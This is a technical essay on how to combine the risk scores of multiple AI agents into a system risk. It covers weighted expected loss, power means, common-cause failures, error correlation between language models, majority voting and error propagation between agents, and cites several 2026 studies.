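Safety engineers use different measures for total expected deaths and for deaths per hour of exposure. *Risk Metrics*, a list of definitions from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, includes *potential loss of life*, the expected number of deaths per year in a group. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* defines it as the sum of the individual risks of everyone exposed. *Risk Metrics* also lists the *fatal accident rate*, the expected number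 of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, which is suited to comparing activities. This rate doesn't distinguish one accident that kills ten people from ten accidents that kill one each.

The sum of the agents' risks is the figure to report for deciding whether to run the system or how many staff should handle its mistakes. A rate is better for comparing systems of different sizes. The plain mean is a rate per agent, which is informative only if the agents do similar amounts of work.

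If the agents handle different numbers of tasks, the average should be weighted by use. Suppose the risk scores of agents A, B and C are failure rates of 2, 5 and 10 percent per task, and A handles 10,000 tasks a day, B 1,000 and C 100. The expected number of failures is 200 + 50 + 10 = 260 a day, or 2.3 percent of tasks. If A and C swap workloads, it rises to 1,052 a day, or 9.5 percent. The unweighted mean is 5.7 percent in both cases.

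When failures differ in cost, the weights should also reflect the amount at stake. The Basel Committee calculates the expected loss on a loan by multiplying three factors: the probability of default, the amount owed at default, and the share the bank won't recover. Suppose A approves payments of $10,000, B payments of $1,000 and C payments of $100, and half the money is lost when an agent fails. At failure rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, the expected losses per payment are $100, $25 and $5. A is the most reliable agent, but it accounts for $100 of the $130 expected loss when each agent approves one payment.

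Multiplying averages like this is safe only if the factors are unrelated. Lehman and colleagues warn that the expected value of a product usually isn't the product of the expected values. Suppose half of an agent's payments are for $100 and half are for $10,000, it fails on 1 percent of the small ones and 3 percent of the large ones, and each failure loses the whole payment. Its average failure rate is 2 percent and its average payment is $5,050, which suggests an expected loss of $101 per payment. The correct figure is $150.50, because the agent fails more often on large payments. For a related reason, the Basel Committee requires banks using its advanced approach to estimate the unrecovered share of a loan for an economic downturn, when that share tends to be higher than average.

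### When damage grows faster than the number of failures

Two simultaneous failures may do more than twice the damage of one, for instance if staff can quickly correct a single error but can't trace several at once. Suppose the damage is $1,000 times the square of the number of failures, so that one failure costs $1,000, two cost $4,000 and three cost $9,000. The expected damage then depends on how often A, B and C fail together:

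| How the agents fail | Mean risk | Expected failures per run | Expected damage per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 0.057 | 0.17 | $170 |
| Independently | 0.057 | 0.17 | $186 |
| A only with B, and B only with C | 0.057 | 0.17 | $350 |

In the last row, 2 percent of runs cost $9,000, 3 percent cost $4,000 and 5 percent cost $1,000, for an average of $350 per run. Agents that share a base model may well be closer to this row than to the others.

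Squaring the expected number of failures and multiplying by $1,000 gives 0.17² × $1,000, or about $29, which isn't the right answer in any row. *Linearity of Expectation*, a set of lecture slides from a University of Washington computer science course, notes that the expected value of a function generally differs from the function of the expected value. In its example, a number is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The number's expected value is 0, but its square is always 1.

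The expected square of the number of failures is the sum of the agents' risks plus twice the sum, over all pairs of agents, of the probability that both fail. Linearity of expectation still applies to these terms, but the per-agent scores don't include the pair probabilities.

Dutch flood policy has dealt with disproportionate harm by adding a measure of spread to the expected total. TU Delft describes a proposed national criterion that limits the expected number of deaths per year plus three times its standard deviation. Suppose one installation has a 1 in 100 chance per year of an accident that kills one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1, so the criterion gives about 0.31 for the first and 3.01 for the second. The same formula, applied to the number of failures per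 run of A, B and C, gives 1.30, 1.36 and 1.87 for the table's three rows.

### *AURA*'s average and its variance

*AURA* also combines an average with a measure of spread, but the spread is that of the scores rather than of the total harm. Its average, called gamma, covers a single action by an agent, such as submitting a sign-up form. The action gets a risk score from 0 to 1 for each relevant combination of a dimension, such as privacy or consent, and a context, such as an untrusted website. Gamma is the weighted average of these scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

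γ = 100 × Σ (weight of the dimension × weighted average of its scores across contexts) / (sum of the dimension weights)

Because gamma is a mean, a few high scores can have little effect on it when most scores are low. *AURA* therefore also reports the weighted variance of the scores and a concentration coefficient, which is 200 times the standard deviation and ranges from 0 to 100. If gamma is low but the variance is high, one or two combinations carry most of the risk, and *AURA* recommends reviewing them. If gamma is high and the variance is low, the risk is widespread and requires broad measures.

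The same calculation works for agents. With equal weights, the system in which nine agents never fail and one fails 90 percent of the time has the same gamma, 9, as a system of ten agents that each fail 9 percent of the time. The concentration coefficient is 54 for the first system and 0 for the second.

The variance helps only if someone acts on it. Under *AURA*'s sample thresholds, a gamma below 30 means automatic approval, so both of these systems would be approved. The framework can also ask a human when the variance is high. In its worked example, an agent that fills in web forms gets a gamma of 58 and a variance of 0.07. Its highest score is 0.80, for consent, and the agent then has to confirm the user's email address and identity before it submits anything.

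### Rules between the mean and the maximum

Some rules build the concern about high scores into the average itself. A *power mean* raises each score to a power *t*, averages the results, and takes the *t*-th root:

power mean = ((p₁ᵗ + p₂ᵗ + … + pₙᵗ) / n)^(1/t)

When *t* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. Larger values of *t* give more weight to the high scores, and the result approaches the maximum as *t* grows. For A, B and C, the result is 0.066 when *t* is 2, 0.072 when *t* is 3 and 0.090 when *t* is 10. The square of the quadratic mean (*t* = 2) equals the square of the ordinary mean plus the variance, so this rule combines an average and a measure of spread, which *AURA* reports separately.

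*CES function, generalised mean and Human Poverty Index* reports that the UN Development Programme used a power mean with *t* above 1 for its Human Poverty Index because it considered this the best way to combine different kinds of deprivation. Choosing *t* is a value judgement. The quadratic mean (*t* = 2) of A, B and C is 0.066, which isn't the probability or expected number of anything in the system's logs, so test data can't show whether 2 was the right choice for *t*.

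Power means also require a scale with a true zero, which probabilities and losses have. If the zero point is only a convention, a theorem cited by Marichal implies that only the ordinary mean and the limiting cases, the minimum and maximum, give consistent results. For example, if one system has severity scores of 1 and 5 and another has two scores of 3.5, their quadratic means are 3.61 and 3.5, so the first system looks worse. If the scale starts 10 points higher, the first system's scores become 11 and 15 and the second's become 13.5. The quadratic means are then 13.15 and 13.5, so the second system looks worse.

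Another option is to add a penalty for agents above the average. Almen and Dentcheva give a formula based on the *upper semideviation*, which measures how far values lie above their mean:

system risk = mean + κ × (average amount by which agents exceed the mean)

Agents at or below the mean count as zero in the second average, and κ is between 0 and 1. Of A, B and C, only C is above the mean. Its excess is 0.0433, which averages to 0.0144 over the three agents. The system risk is therefore 0.071 with κ = 1 and 0.064 with κ = 0.5.

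*Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) uses a more general version that replaces the average excess with a power mean of the excesses, of order *t*. With *t* = 2 and κ = 1, the system risk for the three agents is 0.082. When *t* = 1, the penalty for one agent at 0.9 among nine at 0 is the same as for one agent at 0 among nine at 0.9, because the total distance above a mean always equals the total distance below it. When *t* = 2, the penalty in the first case is three times as large as in the second.

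Both papers use the penalty partly for fairness. Almen and Dentcheva apply their approach to disaster relief, where no area should bear much more risk than the others. Dentcheva and Tian apply theirs to classifiers, which should not make far more mistakes about one group of people than about another. Unequal risk among agents isn't in itself unfair to anyone, so using the penalty in a system risk score needs a different justification. The penalty also doesn't turn the mean into an any-failure probability. With κ at most 1, the result, like a power mean, never exceeds the highest score, while the any-failure probability for A, B and C is at least that high.

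Whether uneven risks are worse than even ones depends on the harm. The table compares the two systems of ten agents, assuming that the agents fail independently:

| Measure | One agent at 0.9, nine at 0 | Ten agents at 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean plus penalty (κ = 1, *t* = 1) | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Quadratic mean | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Expected failures per run | 0.90 | 0.90 |
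| Probability of at least one failure | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Expected square of the number of failures | 0.90 | 1.63 |

The penalty, the quadratic mean and the maximum all give the uneven system a higher risk score. That ranking is correct if a single failure is enough to cause the harm, but not if damage grows with the square of the number of failures. In that case the even system is riskier, because it has two or more failures in 23 percent of runs, while the uneven system never has more than one.

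## What if the agents fail for the same reason?

Agents can fail together without exchanging a single message. If A, B and C run on the same base model, a question that confuses the model will tend to confuse all three. A badly worded instruction in a shared prompt, an error in a database that they all read, or a broken search tool can have the same effect. (Agents can also fail together because one misleads another, which is the subject of the next section.)

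Reliability engineers call failures that share a cause *common-cause failures*. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. These failures matter most in systems with backups, because a backup is useless if it fails for the same reason as the main part. Reid and colleagues list "monoculture collapse" among the ways that systems of language-model agents fail.

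### Separating shared failures from the rest

The most common way to model a shared cause of failure is the *beta factor*, the fraction of each part's failures caused by a shared event that makes the whole group fail. The remaining failures affect only that part. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the method to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. If each backup pump fails in 1 percent of emergencies and the beta factor is 0.1, a shared event stops every pump in 0.1 percent of emergencies, however many pumps there are.

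The original model assumes identical parts. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, adapt it to agents with different failure rates. They make the shared probability a fraction γ of the best agent's risk, since a cause that makes every agent fail can't occur more often than the best agent fails:

shared risk *c* = γ × (smallest per-agent risk)

remaining risk of agent *i* = (pᵢ − c) / (1 − c)

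The remaining risk is the agent's probability of failing in a run without the shared cause, and the model treats these failures as independent. Suppose half of A's failures come from a shared cause, so that c = 0.01. In the other 99 percent of runs, A fails with probability 0.0101, B with 0.0404 and C with 0.0909. Their overall risks are still 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, but the system's figures change:

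all three fail: 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.0101 × 0.0404 × 0.0909) = 0.0100

at least one fails: 1 − 0.99 × (0.9899 × 0.9596 × 0.9091) = 0.145

| Share of A's failures with a common cause | At least one agent fails | At least two fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162 | 0.0078 | 0.0001 |
| Half | 0.145 | 0.0149 | 0.0100 |
| All | 0.128 | 0.0224 | 0.0200 |

The common cause can raise or lower the system's risk, depending on the structure function. If any single agent's failure causes harm, the risk falls slightly. If harm requires all three agents to fail, the risk rises a hundredfold when half of A's failures are shared, even though the correlations between the agents' failures are still modest, from 0.13 to 0.31. The maximum rule gives 0.10 and the mean rule 0.057 in every row of the table.

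A majority vote fails when at least two agents fail. If the agents fail independently, the vote fails with probability 0.0078, compared with 0.02 for A alone. Using only A becomes safer once the common cause accounts for more than about 84 percent of A's failures.

The formula leaves out causes of failure that affect only some agents. If B and C share a base model and A doesn't, B might fail only in runs where C fails too. The majority vote would then fail with probability 0.051, more than twice the highest figure in the table. Given only the agents' scores and no information about dependence, the vote's failure probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.07.

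### A vote on chemical hazards

Tunctürk and colleagues tested a majority vote in a system that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical, such as a warning that it is flammable. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and returns the hazard codes. The researchers replaced the third agent with three agents built on different models and kept each code that a majority reported. They used saved copies of the pages for nine substances and ran each agent ten times per substance. After dropping three calls that failed for technical reasons, they had 267 results:

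| | Failures in tests | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the agents' results | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The estimates assume that 80 percent of requests concern substances with several hazard statements. All the failures involved these substances. Each range shows how much the estimate varies with the statistical assumptions made before seeing the data, and doesn't include sampling error. The calculated range for the vote assumes that the agents fail independently and that the voting step fails 0.1 percent of the time.

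The vote was much safer than the two weaker agents, but not clearly safer than GPT-5-mini alone. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a group of agents with its best member, because a designer could use that agent alone instead of voting.

The voting step can fail too. If *v* is the probability that it does, then:

system risk = v + (1 − v) × (probability that at least two agents fail)

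Adding agents cannot bring the system risk below *v*, the chance that the voter itself fails. When the researchers set *v* to 5 percent, the calculated range for the vote's risk rose to 8.3–10.8 percent, about the same as Gemini's. For independent agents A, B and C, a voter that fails 5 percent of the time gives a system risk of 0.057, which is higher than B's alone. The vote's only failure in the tests also came from how it combined answers. A call to Gemini was lost, and with two agents left, a code counted only if both reported it. One of them missed a code, so the vote missed it too.

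Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the top of the vote's calculated range only from 6.2 to 7.2 percent. This isn't good evidence that common causes are unimportant here. GPT-5-mini almost never failed, so the formula allows very few shared failures even at γ = 1. The larger danger is that Gemini and Qwen fail together and outvote GPT-5-mini, but the formula treats nearly all of their failures as independent.

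If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, we would expect them to fail together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures involved one substance and all of Qwen's involved three others. With seven substances, this lack of overlap would happen by chance four times in seven. Ten runs on one substance provide much less information than runs on ten substances, so the effective sample size is somewhere between 9 and 267. Counting each substance only once widened the ranges to 0.4–33.5 percent for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7 percent for the vote. The study is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about these models.

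### How many independent agents is a group worth?

The *effective number* of agents expresses correlation as a loss of group size. Suppose each of *N* agents fails with probability *p*, and the failures of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the number of failures is Np(1 − p) from the agents themselves plus N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of agents that fail, a formula that also appears in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026):

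variance = p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For *M* independent agents, the variance is p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents whose votes would vary as much:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Hidden Clones* (2026) credits this formula to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. The result is *N* when the correlation ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1. As the number of agents grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example that a thousand agents with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones.

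*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested trading signals from language models. Three signals had a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent signals. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with the 64.9 percent expected if they were independent. That expected figure implies that a single signal was right about 60 percent of the time, so the vote added essentially nothing.

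The effective number describes how much the vote varies, which doesn't fully determine how often the majority is wrong. Consider two large groups:

- In the first, each agent is right 90 percent of the time on half of the questions and 60 percent of the time on the other half.
- In the second, each agent is right 80 percent of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 30 percent of the time on the remaining tenth.

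In both groups, every agent is right 75 percent of the time overall and the correlation is 0.12, so the effective number is at most about 8. But when the groups are large, the majority is almost always right in the first and is wrong on a tenth of the questions in the second. *Odds Law* proves more generally that as a group grows, its majority's error rate approaches the probability that a shared cause makes each agent more likely to be wrong than right.

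Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate this limit for one specific model. Each agent has a hidden score that follows a normal distribution, and it makes an error when the score crosses a threshold. The correlation ρ between the hidden scores comes from a factor that affects all agents equally. If each agent is right with probability *p* above one half, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is:

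Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is right 80 percent of the time and ρ = 0.6, the majority's error rate can't fall below about 14 percent, however many agents vote. If the agents were independent, it would approach zero as more of them voted.

### Copies of a model, and models from the same company

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Small models from four families, including Llama and Mistral, received questions with one true answer and one false one, and the agents answered separately so they couldn't influence one another. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for two agents running the same model and 0.40 for two running different models. Ten agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents if they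 run the same model, and about 2.2 if they run different models.

Copies of Llama then bet against each other in a simulated prediction market. Ten agents were 67.6 percent accurate, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent. With 5 to 40 agents, accuracy stayed between 66.0 and 69.6 percent, with no upward trend.

Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answers that people prefer, appears to cause some of the correlation. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, so the correlations may be higher than on other tasks.

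Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried a similar idea on competition mathematics, with less success. It assigned each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, and concluded that this didn't solve the problem.

Buying models from different companies may not prevent shared failures, according to Ross, So and colleagues (2026) in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They asked seven models to trade a stock in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each model's decisions that followed from the gap between the stock's price and its true value, then measured how closely the rest matched across the 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models matched more closely, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.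 They estimate that averaging over any number of such models would leave about half of a single model's variance, 0.010 out of 0.021.

This doesn't contradict Begin and colleagues, who compared copies of one model with different models. Ross and colleagues compared different models throughout, some of which came from the same company. Li and Hai made both comparisons, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on whether to approve items such as computer programs and factual claims. Repeated runs of one model had a median hidden-score correlation of 1.00, compared with about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. After they adjusted for capability and type of task, belonging to the same family had no clear effect. (For agents that are wrong 20 percent of the time, a hidden-score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37, close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues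 found.)

There is therefore good evidence that using one model for every agent creates strong dependence, but weaker evidence that a shared provider doesn't matter. Few of the 21 pairs in the trading study could have shared a provider, and the pairs overlap because they come from only seven models. The study also measured how similar the trading decisions were, and similar decisions aren't necessarily wrong.

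Similar behaviour helped the simulated market when the agents had accurate information, because they all pushed the price towards the true value. Ross and colleagues then told every agent, in the same false commentary, that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Each market used only one language model, but the commentary misled all three models tested. A shared data source can therefore be a common cause of failure even for agents with different base models.

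An assessor who can't rely on company names needs another way to predict which models will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use file compression. If two responses share a lot of structure, a compressor can store them together in much less space than it needs to store them separately. They compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts this way, after correcting for length and for how often each character occurred. Pairs with less similar answers gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning, the average rank correlation between dissimilarity and shared wrong answers ranged from −0.106 to −0.216, depending on how they measured meaning.

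They also used the measure to choose teams of five models. Under majority vote, the most diverse teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other teams of similar accuracy. When a team needed four matching votes to answer, the diverse teams abstained more often and were no more accurate when they did answer. The measure could help choose models, but the correlation is too small for it to replace a test of whether the chosen models fail together.

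### What voting still achieves

Redundancy can still help when errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and their errors coincided more often than expected by chance. This time, AI coding agents using 23 models wrote the programs in three programming languages from the original specification. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening then ran on a million random inputs.

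Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Changing the model or the programming language didn't remove this common cause.

A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131 per million inputs. About 68 percent of the possible groups of three had no failures at all. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the average would have been less than one failure per million, so an assessor who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of more than a hundred.

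When agents differ in quality, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best agent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The same answers therefore give a failure rate of 15.7 percent if a wrong vote causes the harm, and 1.6 percent if harm requires every model to be wrong. The lower figure applies only if the system can recognise the right answer when only one model gives it.

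Claims of extremely high reliability from voting usually depend on independence. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the company Lyzr, report that up to 13 agents, each wrong 5 percent of the time, can achieve 3.4 errors per million. The paper also gives a formula for correlated agents:

system risk = (1 − ρ) × (risk under independence) + ρ × p

This is a common-cause model in which all the agents share one outcome in a fraction ρ of cases. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families at about 0.08. Their formula then gives an error rate of at least 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the reported rate. With 13 agents, the highest correlation compatible with 3.4 errors per million is about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues made an error in rearranging the formula, which led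 them to say that correlations as high as 0.99 would be tolerable.

Accounting for dependence also improves predictions on new data. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from half of their test items, then predicted the losses from various committees' mistakes on the other half. The predictions explained 84 percent of the variation in losses when errors were assumed to be independent, and 97 percent when the correlations were included.

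Correlations helped less in choosing how many votes an approval should require. Always using a simple majority gave an average loss of 60.25 on the paper's scale. Choosing the number of votes based on how harmful wrong approvals and wrong rejections are, while still assuming independent errors, reduced this to 52.50. Including the correlations reduced it further to 50.77, so most of the improvement came from accounting for the harm of each kind of mistake.

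### A shock that more agents can't dilute

Common causes also affect the size of the worst losses. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, consider a large number of agents that share a base model. In a simplified version of their model, agent *k* has this loss:

Lₖ = J + ξₖ

The shock *J* is the same for every agent. It equals *M* with probability *p* and is 0 otherwise. The losses ξₖ are independent across agents and have mean μ.

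The average loss per agent is *J* plus the average of the ξₖ. As the number of agents grows, the average of the ξₖ approaches μ, while *J* stays the same because all agents share it. The average loss therefore approaches M + μ in runs with a shock and μ in all other runs. Its expected value is pM + μ.

Now take the expected shortfall over the worst share α of runs, and suppose that shocks are rarer than this (p ≤ α). The worst runs then include every run with a shock, which make up a fraction p/α of them, so:

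expected shortfall → pM/α + μ

The number of agents doesn't appear in this limit, so adding agents can't reduce the expected shortfall below it. With a shock of size 1 and probability 0.01, and no other losses, the mean loss is 0.01. The worst 5 percent of runs consist of the 1 percent with a loss of 1 and another 4 percent with no loss, so the expected shortfall is 0.20. The table compares this with agents that each lose 1 with probability 0.01 independently:

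| Number of agents | Mean loss per agent | Expected shortfall, independent losses | Expected shortfall, common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.20 |

The maximum and mean rules both give all six of these cases a score of 0.01 if the per-agent risk is an expected loss, and 0.20 if it is an expected shortfall.

Nagaraj and Lee checked the result with simulations of up to 2,048 agents. For a shock probability of 0.03 and other losses averaging 0.15, the formula gives a floor of 0.75, and the simulated value was 0.752. The simulations confirm the algebra but don't show how likely such a shock is for real agents. Nagaraj and Lee state that their parameters are illustrative and that estimating them from real deployments remains an open problem.

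They conclude that lowering the floor requires preventing the shock or limiting how many agents depend on the same model. Expected shortfall doesn't always show the benefit of limiting this dependence. Suppose half of the agents move to another base model, and each model has its own independent shock with probability 0.01. Some shock now occurs in about 2 percent of runs, but it usually affects only half of the agents. These runs all fall within the worst 5 percent, so the expected shortfall remains 0.20. Over the worst 1 percent of runs, it falls from 1 to about 0.5. An assessor who wants the score to reflect the benefit of a second base model therefore has to average over a smaller share of the worst runs.

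## What if the agents influence one another?

Suppose one agent, the sender, writes a report, and another, the receiver, uses it to produce the system's final answer. The sender is wrong 10 percent of the time. After a correct report, the receiver is wrong 2 percent of the time. After a wrong report, a receiver that tends to adopt errors is wrong 60 percent of the time, while one that checks the report is wrong only 3 percent of the time. The probability of a wrong final answer is then:

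receiver that adopts errors: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.078

receiver that corrects errors: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.021

In both systems, the agents score 0.10 and 0.02 when tested alone on correct inputs. The maximum rule therefore gives both systems a risk of 0.10, and the mean rule gives both 0.06. The probability that at least one agent errs is also the same in both, 0.118, because a wrong report already counts as an error, whatever the receiver does with it. To tell the systems apart, an assessor needs the receiver's error rate after a wrong report, which can be measured only by giving the receiver wrong reports.

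Unlike the common causes modeled earlier, which changed only the overlap between failures, influence changes the agents' failure rates. The receiver that adopts errors fails 2 percent of the time when tested alone and 7.8 percent of the time in the system. This also limits the mean rule, because isolated tests don't measure the losses that agents cause while working together. Linearity of expectation still holds for those losses.

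In a longer chain, each receiver's answer becomes the message to the next receiver. If every receiver adopts errors at the 60 percent rate and sees only the latest message, the risk after each step is 0.02 + 0.58 × (risk before it). The risk falls from 0.10 to 0.078 and then to 0.065, because each receiver corrects more errors than it introduces, and it settles near 0.048. If receivers are instead wrong 95 percent of the time after a wrong message, the risk rises to about 0.20 after ten receivers and approaches 0.29. It approaches the same level even if the first agent is never wrong.

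### Errors that can only add

The *noisy-OR* rule is a simple way to carry risk from one agent to the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, apply it to systems of language models. They assume that an agent's output is wrong if the agent makes an error of its own or accepts an error from at least one sender. Let u be the probability of an error of its own, rᵢ the probability that sender i's message is wrong, and aᵢ the probability that the receiver accepts the message if it is wrong. Then:

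receiver's risk = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − a₁r₁)(1 − a₂r₂)…

This is the product formula for an any-failure system, applied to the possible sources of one agent's error. The calculation starts with the agents that receive no messages, then moves to the agents they send messages to, and so on. If two agents exchange messages back and forth, each new message counts as a separate step.

Noisy-OR can reproduce both versions of the two-agent chain. An acceptance probability of 0.592 gives a final risk of 0.078, and one of 0.010 gives 0.021, so the receiver can end up much safer than its sender. But in noisy-OR, a sender's errors cannot lower the receiver's risk below u, which is 0.02 here. If wrong reports contain such obvious mistakes that the receiver redoes the work carefully and is then wrong only 1 percent of the time, the final risk is 0.019. No acceptance probability can reproduce that result.

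The formula also assumes that the possible sources of error are independent. Suppose the receiver has two senders that are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and it accepts each wrong message with probability 0.6. Noisy-OR gives a risk of 0.134. If the senders share a base model and are always wrong together, the risk is 0.102, provided the receiver judges the two messages separately. Even if two matching errors always convinced it, the risk would be 0.118. (A receiver that gives in only when two senders agree needs a term for all three agents, which is a matter for the next section.)

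Getting the inputs is harder than doing the calculation. Liu and colleagues estimate u from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, or from the confidence it reports in its output. They estimate the acceptance probability by asking the receiving model how far it accepted the message. The formula needs the acceptance rate for wrong messages only, but during a run nobody knows which messages are wrong.

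They tested the rule on systems of four agents answering mathematics, medical and programming questions. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Compared with using each agent's uncertainty alone, noisy-OR raised the AUROC in 52 of 54 comparisons, and the average relative gain was 6.1 percent. For medical questions in a chain of models with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.79 when the models stated their own confidence.

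The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving every estimate would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC is a good reason to use the estimates to choose which answers a person should review. But a system risk score needs an estimate of 0.078 to mean a 7.8 percent chance of error, and a high AUROC doesn't show that it does.

### Interaction-Effect Propagation

Ganguly and colleagues object that noisy-OR fixes in advance how a sender's error can affect the receiver. Their method, Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop), instead learns separate effects for correct and incorrect senders from records of past runs. Either effect can raise or lower the receiver's risk.

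The method works with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turn a probability into a number that can take any value. A probability of 2 percent becomes −3.89, 50 percent becomes 0, and 60 percent becomes 0.41. The steps are:

1. Record a complete run, and draw an arrow from each agent to every agent that read its output.
2. Give each agent a local score in log-odds, based on a sign of its uncertainty, such as the confidence it states.
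3. For each arrow, use a text encoder to convert the task, the two agents' roles and their two outputs into a list of numbers. From this list, a small neural network calculates two effects on the receiver's log-odds of error: δ⁰ if the sender is correct and δ¹ if it is wrong.
4. Average the two effects according to the sender's estimated risk r, since nobody knows yet whether the sender was correct: (1 − r)δ⁰ + rδ¹.
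5. Add the averages for all senders to the receiver's local score, and convert the sum back into a probability. This is the receiver's estimated risk, which becomes r in step 4 for the agents that read its output.

The method trains its networks so that the estimates fit the known right and wrong answers as closely as possible. Unlike noisy-OR, it can represent a receiver that does better after a wrong message (negative δ¹) and one that turns a correct answer into a wrong one (positive δ⁰).

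Averaging log-odds is a shortcut that can be badly wrong. In the two-agent chain, the receiver that adopts errors has log-odds of −3.89 after a correct report and 0.41 after a wrong one. The weighted average is −3.46, which gives a risk of 3.0 percent, but the true risk is 7.8 percent. For the receiver that corrects errors, the shortcut gives the right answer, 2.1 percent. Ganguly and colleagues derive a limit on the discrepancy, which grows when the sender's correctness is uncertain and strongly affects the receiver. For the receiver that adopts errors, the limit is 8.0 percentage points. Training may offset part of the discrepancy because it fits the effects to actual errors. The exact calculation must consider every combination of right and wrong senders, so the amount of computation doubles with each additional sender.

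The tests used systems of four agents in three arrangements. In a chain, each agent received only the previous agent's output. In a fully connected system, each agent received all earlier outputs. In a hierarchy, a summarizer combined answers that specialists had produced separately. All agents ran on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and the text part of WebQA (questions about web content).

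To find out whether the exchange between agents carries useful information, Ganguly and colleagues compared IE-Prop with an estimator that saw the receiver's task, role and output but no incoming messages. IE-Prop had the higher AUROC in 46 of 54 comparisons on the mathematics and medical questions. The average gains were:

| Arrangement | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
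| Chain | +0.015 | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Fully connected | +0.036 | +0.060 | +0.123 |
| Hierarchy | +0.023 | +0.087 | +0.068 |

In chains, carrying risk along several steps, instead of using only the previous agent's local score, accounted for a gain of 0.024. The method also identified errors that an agent made after receiving a correct message. For these errors in the medical chain, its AUROC was 0.68, 0.72 and 0.88 for the three model sizes.

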